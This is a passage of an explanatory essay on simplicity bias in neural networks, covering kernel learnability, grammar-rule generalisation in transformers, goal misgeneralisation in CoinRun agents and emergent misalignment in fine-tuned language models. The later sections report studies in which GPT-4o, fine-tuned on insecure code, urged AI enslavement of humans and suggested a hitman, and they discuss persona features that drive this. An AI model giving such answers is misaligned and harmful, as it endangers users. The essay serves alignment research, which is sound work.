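The number $\kappa$ acts as a threshold. The learner has mostly learned the patterns with eigenvalues well above it and barely learned those well below it. More examples lower the threshold. A ridge penalty raises it, and stopping training early has roughly the same effect. This explains why, as Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues observed, networks stopped early do about equally well with training sets of different sizes. Early on, training time sets the threshold, so extra examples make little difference.

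If $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, the expected squared error on new noisy labels is

$$E(f) = E_0\left(\sum_i (1-\mathcal{L}_i)^2\,v_i^2 + \epsilon^2\right), \qquad E_0 = \frac{n}{n - \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}$$

Canatar and colleagues had obtained an equivalent formula with methods from statistical physics. Unlike the conservation law, the formula isn't rigorous, because Simon and colleagues assume that replacing the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones doesn't change the error. The assumption works well in practice. The formula's predictions matched the results of four-layer ReLU networks 500 units wide on artificial tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in one of these experiments they still matched at a width of 20. The experiments were small, and the formula covers only squared error.

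Suppose there are 64 possible inputs and a kernel with 64 eigenfunctions, four with an eigenvalue of 1 and 60 with an eigenvalue of 0.01. We compare a target built from the first four patterns with one built from the other 60. Both have unit size and no noise, so predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 1. At $\kappa = 0.1$, each of the four patterns has a learnability of $1/1.1 = 0.91$ and each of the 60 has $0.01/0.11 = 0.09$. These add up to 9.1, so this is the state of the learner after about nine examples. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\kappa$. (The numbers of examples aren't whole because the values of $\kappa$ are round.)

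| $\kappa$ | Examples | Learnability, each of the 4 | Learnability, each of the 60 | Error, target from the 4 | Error, target from the 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.014 | 1.42 |
| 0.01 | 34.0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 58.5 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

With nine examples, the error on the second target is 100 times as large as on the first. It is also worse than the error from predicting 0, so the learner would have done better with no data at all. Simon and colleagues show that the first few examples raise the error on pattern $i$ whenever

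$$\lambda_i < \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{2\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

which is 0.44 here. The learner sees a few values of a hard pattern and attributes them to the easy patterns, which fit those values equally well. Something similar may have happened to the strongly biased networks that did worse than chance on five-bit parity.

If we swap the eigenvalues of the first four patterns with those of four others, the list of eigenvalues stays the same, and so do $\kappa$ and the total learnability. But with nine examples, the error on a target built from the first four patterns rises from 0.014 to 1.42, and the error on a target built from the other four falls from 1.42 to 0.014, so which kernel is better depends on the target.

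Giving all 60 hard patterns larger eigenvalues doesn't solve the problem. If each of them has an eigenvalue of 1 and each of the original four has 0.01, each of the 60 reaches a learnability of only 0.15 with nine examples. The error is 0.85 on a target built from the 60 and 1.17 on one built from the four.

### Task-model alignment

Real targets mix easy and hard patterns. Canatar and colleagues measure the mixture by ordering the eigenfunctions from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and computing the share of the target that lies in the first $\rho$ of them:

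$$C(\rho) = \frac{\sum_{i\le\rho} v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

They call this task-model alignment. If two noise-free targets have the same inputs, the one with the higher $C(\rho)$ at every $\rho$ has a lower relative error for any number of examples.

Canatar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar on the two sets of images, so they couldn't explain the difference alone. But $C(\rho)$ rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the error formula closely predicted both learning curves. They found the same pattern when they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 using a different kernel. Both comparisons changed the images as well as the labels, so they regard alignment here as a heuristic explanation. A stricter comparison would give the same images two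 different sets of labels.

Alignment avoids the circularity of the description lengths in the coloured-digit experiment. The $\lambda_i$ come from the kernel and the inputs, and the $v_i$ come from the labels, so alignment can be computed without training the learner. However, computing $C(\rho)$ requires labels for a large sample. $C(\rho)$ can explain why one task was easier than another, but someone with only nine labelled examples can't use it to check whether their kernel is suitable.

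For a fixed kernel and input distribution, claims (a) and (b) are therefore both true. The ranking of functions is set before any labels are seen and governs what the learner returns on every task, as claim (a) requires. Its usefulness depends entirely on $C(\rho)$, which is consistent with claim (b). Like the original no-free-lunch theorem, the conservation law still allows one kernel to suit all the tasks people actually have, since these could all lie mostly in the same few patterns.

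Simon and colleagues suggest using the theory in AI safety research. One could construct a small problem in which a kernel method has to learn either a desired function or an undesirable but "simpler" one, and calculate which it will learn.

### When fitting noise is harmless

The factor $E_0$ in the error formula multiplies the noise. In the worked example, it rises from 1.7 with nine examples to 11.8 with 58.5, so fitting noisy labels exactly adds much more error as $n$ approaches the number of patterns. It is close to 1 when the learnability is spread very thinly over a huge number of patterns. The learner can then fit the noise using patterns that hardly affect its predictions on new inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and it is one explanation of how networks can fit wrong labels and still generalise.

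Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, argues that overfitting that is benign on one problem is usually harmful on another. He studies linear regression in which a few coordinates of the input matter and a very large number of others only absorb noise. Kernel regression is linear regression with the eigenfunctions as coordinates. Standard training converges to the smallest-norm solution that fits every label. This solution is the same for squared error, absolute error and any other loss that is zero only for an exact fit, even though the best predictions for these losses differ.

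In the simplest of his examples, the only useful coordinate always equals 1, and the label is $1+\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise. The fitted function predicts the mean of the labels, which is the best constant prediction under squared error. Under absolute error, the best constant prediction is the median. Suppose $\xi$ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The labels then have a mean of 2 and a median of 1, and the learner predicts about 2 for every new input. Its expected squared error is 9, the lowest possible, but its expected absolute error is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for predicting the median.

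The two problems have the same data, learner and learned function, so they can't differ in how simple that function is. Shamir's examples therefore support claim (b) even when the training data are identical. But the examples change how we score errors, which is a milder difference between tasks than a change in the target. The conflict also disappears if the noise is symmetric, because the mean and the median then coincide.

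Shamir also finds that, under squared error, the smallest-norm solution generally fails to approach the best linear prediction when the true relationship isn't linear, however much data there is. In one example, the best coefficient on the useful coordinate is positive but the learned one tends to 0. The restriction is much weaker in classification, where only the sign of the prediction matters. Shamir proves that the learner tolerates at least some wrong labels for almost any distribution of the useful coordinates that a linear rule can separate. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite his argument as one reason to doubt that a single simplicity bias could be good for every task.

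### Networks that change their kernel

All of this assumes a fixed kernel, but most useful networks learn new features, so their tangent kernel changes during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and conclude that fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs. Networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods on some targets that depend on only a few input directions.

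As in the grokking experiments, the scale of a network's output can determine whether it learns features. In an experiment that Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights barely moved while the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network's three units used.

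For claim (c), how the kernel changes matters more than the fact that it changes. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the effective kernel of a feature-learning network moves towards the target, and this helps most when the starting kernel is poorly aligned with the task. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) examines one mechanism. With a large enough step size, gradient descent reaches the edge of stability, where the loss surface is about as sharply curved as it can be before training at that step size becomes unstable. Training there increases the kernel's alignment with the target. The detailed theory covers two-layer linear networks and extends only partly to two-layer ReLU networks, so the mechanism in deeper networks remains uncertain.

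In the worked example, suppose the target is a single hard pattern and early training raises its eigenvalue from 0.01 to 1. With nine examples, the error predicted by the formula would fall from 1.42 to 0.02. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes a kernel chosen independently of the training labels, while a network has to learn from those same nine examples which pattern's eigenvalue to raise.

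*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that the hidden layers of wide networks, taken as a whole, do change in the lazy regime, and that earlier researchers missed this because they looked only at single units. That is a good reason to object to the word "lazy", but the tangent kernel still converges to a fixed limit, so the ranking of functions is fixed too.

A changing kernel seems to be just what claim (c) describes, since the order of easy and hard patterns after training depends on the data. But it doesn't by itself refute claim (a), because a network can have a fixed ranking of functions that isn't the ranking of any fixed kernel. For example, the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay changes during training, but the penalty on each function stays the same. In that case, the change in the kernel describes how training finds a function with a low penalty.

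Pretraining makes a stronger case for claim (c). Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training. If so, the tangent kernel stays roughly constant during fine-tuning, but it comes from pretraining rather than from the random starting weights. In the test of claim (c) proposed earlier, researchers could then compare the rankings of the pretrained and fresh copies directly by computing $C(\rho)$ for both before fine-tuning.

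## Grammar rules learned from ambiguous sentences

For most networks, nobody can write down the full ranking of functions as one can for a kernel. On some language tasks, however, researchers can write down the rules that compete and compare their complexity directly. The best-studied task is turning English statements into questions, with training examples that fit two rules:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do") to the front.
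- The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

The first statement below fits both rules, and the second separates them.

| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dog does bark. | Does the dog bark? | Does the dog bark? |
| The dogs that don't bark do bite. | Do the dogs that don't bark bite? | Don't the dogs that bark do bite? |

Children learn the hierarchical rule, although they rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules. Noam Chomsky argued that this is because people have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules.

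In the standard version of the task for networks, the network has to turn a statement into a question in half of the training examples and copy the statement in the other half. The statements it turns into questions never have a clause before the main auxiliary, but the ones it copies can. In the test, it has to form questions from statements that do have a clause there. The usual score is how often the network's first word is the main auxiliary, so the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%.

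### Architecture and training time

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of each recurrent network design on this task, using different random seeds to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Small changes in design changed the rule that networks learned. The GRU, a relative of the LSTM, had a median score of 1% without attention, a mechanism for looking back at the input words, and 78% with one kind of it. The LSTM's median score never exceeded 5% with any standard kind of attention. Scores also varied with the seed, and copies of one design ranged from 17% to 90%.

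None of these designs had a general preference for hierarchy. On a second task, networks had to change verbs from past to present tense, which requires deciding whether each verb is singular or plural. All the networks that read word by word made the verb agree with the nearest preceding noun instead of its subject. Only a network built around each sentence's correct parse tree followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, with scores of 99% and 94%. The same design scored 5% and 7% when its trees always branched to the right. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture.

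Earlier researchers had stopped training transformers once accuracy on familiar sentence types levelled off, and had reported scores below 20% on unfamiliar ones. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) kept training for 300,000 steps. The average score rose to about 80%, and several seeds came close to 100%. The delay resembles grokking, except that the network moves from one general rule to another instead of from memorising to a rule. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep transformers rarely or never did. Weight norms grew at every depth and did not predict which depths would succeed.

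### What the network has to predict

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the unsuccessful transformers had learned to predict only the question, while Murty's had learned to predict the statement as well. Take the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait". With the full stop, the marker that asks for a question, and the question itself, it makes a sequence of 21 tokens $s_1, \dots, s_{21}$. Language modelling adds up the loss on all of them:

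$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

An objective that covers only the question keeps only the last ten terms. Ahuja and colleagues compared language modelling with two objectives of this kind. One uses separate networks to read and write, and the other, prefix language modelling, uses a single network. They also tested two other objectives, choosing the correct auxiliary and filling in blanks. They used five tasks, including passive sentences and German questions.

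Only language modelling led to high scores on all five tasks. On English questions it averaged about 75% over five seeds, some of which reached 100%. The other objectives stayed below this level on English questions, whatever the depth, width or number of attention heads. Prefix language modelling came closest, with 60% at twelve layers, and equalled language modelling on German questions and passives in some settings. A GRU trained as a language model also learned the hierarchical rule, so McCoy's results depended partly on the training objective.

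The linear rule looks simpler if the only task is choosing which word to move. But a language model must also predict the statements, in which a verb can be several words away from its subject. A network that represents this structure to predict statements can reuse it to form questions. Consistent with this, transformers scored much lower on English questions when Ahuja and colleagues removed the copying examples. Deciding which rule is simpler therefore requires comparing complete accounts of the dataset.

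### Comparing grammars by description length

Ahuja and colleagues made this comparison on an easier task, choosing "swims" or "swim" after a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks". They represented each rule as a probabilistic grammar $G$ that generates whole sentences. They used a context-free grammar, which can put phrases inside phrases, for the hierarchical rule and a regular grammar, which builds a sentence from left to right, for the linear rule. They scored each grammar on the data $D$ by its posterior probability, $p(G \mid D) \propto p(G)\,p(D \mid G)$. A higher posterior means a shorter two-part description, with $-\log_2 p(G)$ bits for the grammar and $-\log_2 p(D \mid G)$ bits for the data.

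The prior $p(G)$ falls as the grammar gains phrase categories and rules. Each extra category adds one bit for encoding the number of categories, plus the bits needed to write out its rules.

Each large grammar generates 180 sentence types, where a type is a sequence of word classes such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The ambiguous training data came from the 120 types that the two grammars share. A smaller pair of grammars shares 12 types. Ahuja and colleagues also scored a memorised list of the types and a one-state grammar, which lets any word class follow any other. The table shows their results, converted to bits and rounded.

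| Grammar | 120 types: grammar | 120 types: data | 120 types: total | 12 types: grammar | 12 types: data | 12 types: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 244 | 49 | 293 |
| Linear | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 274 | 43 | 317 |
| Memorised list | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 405 | 43 | 449 |
| One-state | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 74 | 175 | 248 |

On the 120 types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better, but it needs 63 rules where the hierarchical grammar needs 38. In this larger dataset, both the subject and the object can have relative clauses. A context-free grammar can define a phrase with a relative clause once and use it in both places, which a left-to-right grammar cannot do. On the 12 types, which have no relative clauses, the two grammars are almost the same size, and the one-state grammar is the shortest of the four.

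The transformers' behaviour matched the shortest grammar in both cases. After training on sentences from the 120 types, they chose the verb that agreed with the subject almost every time. After training on the 12 types, they chose it about half the time, as one would expect from a grammar with no agreement rule. (Agreeing with the first noun would also give a perfect score on the main verb, so Ahuja and colleagues checked every verb in the sentence. The first-noun shortcut gets 33% of sentences right on that test, and the transformers did much better.)

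This result supports a description-length criterion, but it depends on which grammars are compared. Without the one-state grammar, the criterion would also have favoured the hierarchical rule on the 12 types, where the transformers showed no preference for it. Hand-building the grammars also exaggerated the hierarchical grammar's lead on the 120 types, which fell from about 330 bits to 97 when an automatic search merged redundant categories. The hierarchical grammar still led under every prior setting that Ahuja and colleagues tried.

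How one counts the data matters even more. The calculation counts each sentence type once, although the 50,000 training sentences come from 120 types and so contain each type about 417 times. Counting every type $k$ times multiplies the data column by $k$. The hand-built linear grammar becomes the shortest at about 11 repetitions, and the memorised list becomes the shortest at about 94. If every training sentence counted, the criterion would therefore predict memorisation, but the transformers did not memorise. Counting types is sensible because the grammars are supposed to describe sentence structure and not word frequencies, but the training loss does not count each type only once.

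Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation. They made the comparison on two datasets and did not extend it to question formation, where a grammar would have to generate pairs of related sentences. The criterion also does not depend on any property of the network. On the 12 types, a two-layer transformer followed the linear rule, while transformers with more than four layers showed no preference.

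### Changing the other sentences

If the whole dataset determines which rule is simpler, changing sentences that are not questions should change how networks form questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept 50,000 question examples and varied the statements that the networks were trained to copy. They trained networks from 50 random seeds on each mixture. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the dogs that don't bark do bite". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end.

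The question examples were the same throughout, and all of them fitted both the hierarchical and the linear rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Making 1% of the statements right-branching sharply lowered the typical score. With 99% right-branching statements, networks consistently learned the linear rule. With no centre-embedded statements, they scored about 25%, which is chance with four auxiliaries to choose from, so they had learned neither rule.

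Qin and colleagues found that the number of different tree structures among the centre-embedded statements also mattered. With fewer than five structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and guessed on very different ones. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the rule in general. This fits the grammar comparison, where the hierarchical grammar beat the alternatives on 120 types but not on 12.

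The effect of proportions is harder to explain by description length. If each sentence type counts once, 500 varied centre-embedded statements should support the hierarchical grammar almost as well as 50,000. Yet when such statements were only 1% of the copying examples, networks learned the linear rule, and they learned it more reliably when those statements were more varied. Counting every sentence would take the proportions into account, but on the agreement task it favours the memorised list. Nobody has calculated the grammar lengths for these question datasets, so these results don't refute the description-length explanation. But the criterion makes a definite prediction only once someone has fixed the data, the way of counting them and the class of grammars.

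The results don't distinguish a global penalty from task-relative simplicity, because a fixed ranking of grammars could produce them, just as a fixed ranking could explain the switch from a shortcut to a reliable feature.

### Different rules from different seeds

On mixed data, the rule a network learns can also depend on its random seed. Qin and colleagues measured how much each network's score on the test questions changed between checkpoints. In every mixture, the networks whose scores stabilized ended at either 100% or 0%. Others kept swinging between the rules long after their training loss had levelled off. All the networks had stable, perfect accuracy on familiar sentence types, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

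Neither account of simplicity bias predicts this variation between runs without additions. Each ranks the two rules, either globally or relative to the data, and so predicts that every run will learn the higher-ranked rule. One could add the volume hypothesis's proposal that training amounts to sampling from the posterior. A difference of $d$ bits in description length would then give odds of $2^d$ to one in favor of the shorter rule. For one run in ten to learn the longer rule, the difference could be only about three bits. With the 97-bit difference in the agreement task, only about one run in $10^{29}$ would learn the linear rule. Posterior sampling could therefore explain the variation only if the two rules had almost the same description length.

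It seems more likely that the network already contains both solutions and is slow to settle on one. Ahuja and colleagues searched partly trained networks for subnetworks by switching off attention heads without changing any weights. In a network that scored 30%, one subset of the heads scored 100% and another scored 0%. Both kinds of subnetwork persisted for most of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

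This helps explain how a network can switch back and forth between rules, but not why one seed leads to the hierarchical rule and another to the linear one. Qin and colleagues criticise the grammar comparison for leaving out the variation between seeds and the delay before the hierarchical rule appears. Their account explains which mixtures make training unstable, but it can't predict the outcome of a particular seed either. The architecture has some effect on the instability. Teney and colleagues found that, on their algorithmic tasks, transformers with small task-specific changes varied much less between seeds than standard ones.

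### Stacks and pretraining

A change of architecture can also make the hierarchical rule easier to learn. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a trainable stack to transformers and recurrent networks. A stack helps with clauses nested inside other clauses, as it does with nested brackets. Some of these networks clearly tended towards the hierarchical rule without receiving any parse trees. One model produced the entire question correctly 32% of the time on average, whereas earlier networks without parse trees typically scored 0%. DuSell and Cotterell remark that simplicity always depends on how the learner is parameterised. In terms of the grammar comparison, a stack makes the hierarchical rule simpler to express without changing the data.

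Pretraining might do the same without a change of architecture. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen reported in 2023 that transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on speech to children generalised hierarchically after fine-tuning on ambiguous questions. According to Ahuja and colleagues, speech to children had this effect with far less data. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) reports that the effect was stronger when the simpler language came first.

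This is close to the test of claim (c) proposed earlier, in which a fresh and a pretrained copy of a network learn from the same ambiguous examples. Transformers without pretraining learned the linear rule in comparable experiments, so pretraining seems to have changed which rule the network preferred. But many of those transformers were trained only briefly, and they might also have learned the hierarchical rule if they had been trained longer as language models. Ordinary text also contains some questions that distinguish the two rules, so the pretraining data may already have included evidence for the hierarchical rule.

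*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by controlling how much direct evidence the training text contains. Yang and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs from scratch on 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child or young adolescent has heard, and tested question formation and three other constructions. The networks did better than chance after only 10 million words but improved more slowly than children do with further input, and the amount of direct evidence alone could not explain the gap. Yang and colleagues also tried three inductive biases inspired by human cognition. These improved the networks' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four constructions, and different biases helped with different ones.

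## Goals and personas learned from ambiguous training

An agent's training can fit two goals, just as a set of example questions can fit two grammar rules, if both goals lead to the same actions in every situation the agent meets. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built such a case from CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward.

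Langosco and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. After training, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

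The number of coins collected partly hides the failure, since a running agent hits many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent survived more often. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept running past it.

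Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and more randomisation reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Agents had more trouble unlearning location in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, initially lay in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a larger region around that corner, agents kept using location until the region was quite large.

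A fixed ranking of functions can account for this. When the coin is always at the end, getting the coin and running right fit the training data equally well, so the inductive bias determines which goal the agent learns. When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, an agent that only runs right misses it in about one level in a hundred, so that goal fits less well. Similarly, in the coloured-digit experiment, networks gave up the simpler feature once its errors had raised the loss enough.

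It is less clear that the ranking is by simplicity. Langosco and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either goal. They suggest that agents learn a proxy when it uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because keys turn up more often than rewards, not because "collect keys" is a simpler goal than "open chests".

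Even within CoinRun, the same training produced two different proxies. The learning method has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place the critic valued most. Ranking goals by simplicity cannot explain why the two parts disagree, but ranking functions by simplicity might, because choosing a move and predicting reward are different functions whose simplest solutions need not match.

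### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuned language models sometimes make the opposite error and learn something much broader than their training data required. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a news report on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gives a 50% rate of misaligned answers for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

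In the control experiments, as summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the request framed it as educational. The code was insecure in the educational version too, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause the broad change.

The percentages should be read with some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to grade the same answers, and that the scores do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. These problems cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

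Betley and colleagues suggested that training on one kind of bad behaviour reinforces such behaviour internally, but they did not identify the exact mechanism. Later work by the same group found that training data without bad behaviour can also cause broad changes in a model. In one case, which the group's leader, Owain Evans, described in an interview with Qureshi, the researchers added 90 harmless biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, to the training data. After training, the model identified itself as Hitler. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

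*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for all of these results. Pretraining on text teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who inserts vulnerabilities into code unasked is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who does so on request may just be following instructions. This accounts for the educational control. It also fits the results of a technique called inoculation prompting. When researchers keep the insecure answers but add an explicit request for them, the broad misalignment does not appear.

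In terms of Bayes' rule, the fine-tuning data $D$ must choose between a broad hypothesis (a malicious assistant) and a narrow one (a good assistant that writes insecure code):

$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{broad})}{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}$$

If both hypotheses predict the insecure code equally well, the last ratio is 1 and their relative probability depends only on the prior. Pretraining text presumably contains far more malicious people than good programmers who always leave security holes, so the broad hypothesis has the higher prior.

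Equal fit is a strong assumption, however. If a malicious character would write insecure code only 80% of the time, the narrow rule would encode the data in 0.32 fewer bits per example, or about 1,900 fewer bits over 6,000 examples. The persona explanation therefore works only if fine-tuning can combine the persona with a specific habit of writing insecure code.

The Hitler example is easier to explain as compression. Suppose each of the 90 facts takes 10 bits to store, so a list of them takes 900. Picking out one person among a million takes about 20 bits, and a model that already knows the person's biography can derive all 90 facts from those 20 bits. A network with random weights would save nothing by learning the name, because it could not infer anything about soup or composers from it.

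### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for personas inside the model. They first reproduced the effect with other kinds of data. For each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, while training it on correct answers did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of safety training does not fully explain it.

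They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool approximates the list of activations $h$ at one layer as a combination of a few directions $v_i$ out of a large stock, here 2.1 million:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \text{most } a_i = 0$$

Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so the directions describe distinctions that were useful before any fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most on the test prompts and tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

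$$h' = h + s\,v_i$$

Ten directions controlled misalignment best. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the others were connected with sarcasm. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with these features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with the features and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

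Steering is a causal test showing that these directions can produce and remove the behaviour, but it does not show why fine-tuning strengthened them instead of learning the narrow rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening the personas lowers the training loss by making the wrong answers more probable, and that this also produces the rest of the personas' behaviour. A narrow rule would lower the loss too, so this alone does not explain why fine-tuning strengthened the personas instead.

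A single villain persona also does not fully explain the bad behaviour. Different training sets produced different mixtures of it, none of which matched the effect of any one direction. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakened other features. Restoring them realigned the models, but suppressing many of them in the original model did little to misalign it.

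### Is the broad persona cheaper than the narrow rule?

A malicious character is far more complicated to describe from scratch than a habit of writing insecure code. After pretraining, the order may reverse. The model has already learned the character, so the broad solution only has to strengthen it everywhere. The narrow solution has to strengthen it only for coding requests, or else build the habit separately. If this is right, earlier training has changed the simplicity ranking of two functions that fit the same data, which is claim (c).

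There is good evidence that the broad solution is cheap. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment by changing a single weight matrix $W$ in the simplest possible way:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

The change adds a fixed direction $b$ to the matrix's output, scaled by how far the input $x$ points along $a$. If the matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, specifying the change takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

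Reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, even though each reward is a single number and carries little information. They concluded that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Broad misalignment was also easy to reverse. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure answers returned to a misalignment score of 0.1% after fine-tuning on only 120 secure ones.

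None of this establishes that the narrow rule is more complex. Wang and colleagues also retrained the misaligned model on correct health advice, and its misalignment score fell to 0.5%. The model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so a network can keep at least part of the narrow habit without the broad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. We would expect this if the narrow solution were more complex, but other schedules or an explicit penalty might still produce it.

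*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) comes close to the test of claim (c) proposed earlier, because it applies the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. The architecture and the fine-tuning data were the same, so the difference came from what the weights already contained. In a related result, Zhang and colleagues found that activations on the test prompts, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict the alignment scores afterwards.

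However, the effect changed sign repeatedly during pretraining, so the checkpoints do not show a persona becoming steadily simpler for the model as it trains on more text. The paper conjectures that the representations this generalisation depends on may suddenly break and recover. This is compatible with claim (c) but makes the ranking hard to predict.

Later training may matter as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits and then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, but its alignment in other areas suffered much less than that of a model without this reinforcement learning. The comparison does not show that rewarding beneficial traits in particular made the difference, since a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

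A defender of claim (a) can still describe these results in terms of complexity conditional on earlier training. But nobody could have found the Hitler persona by comparing the complexity of candidate functions without knowing what the model had been trained on.

### Would training favour simple goals?

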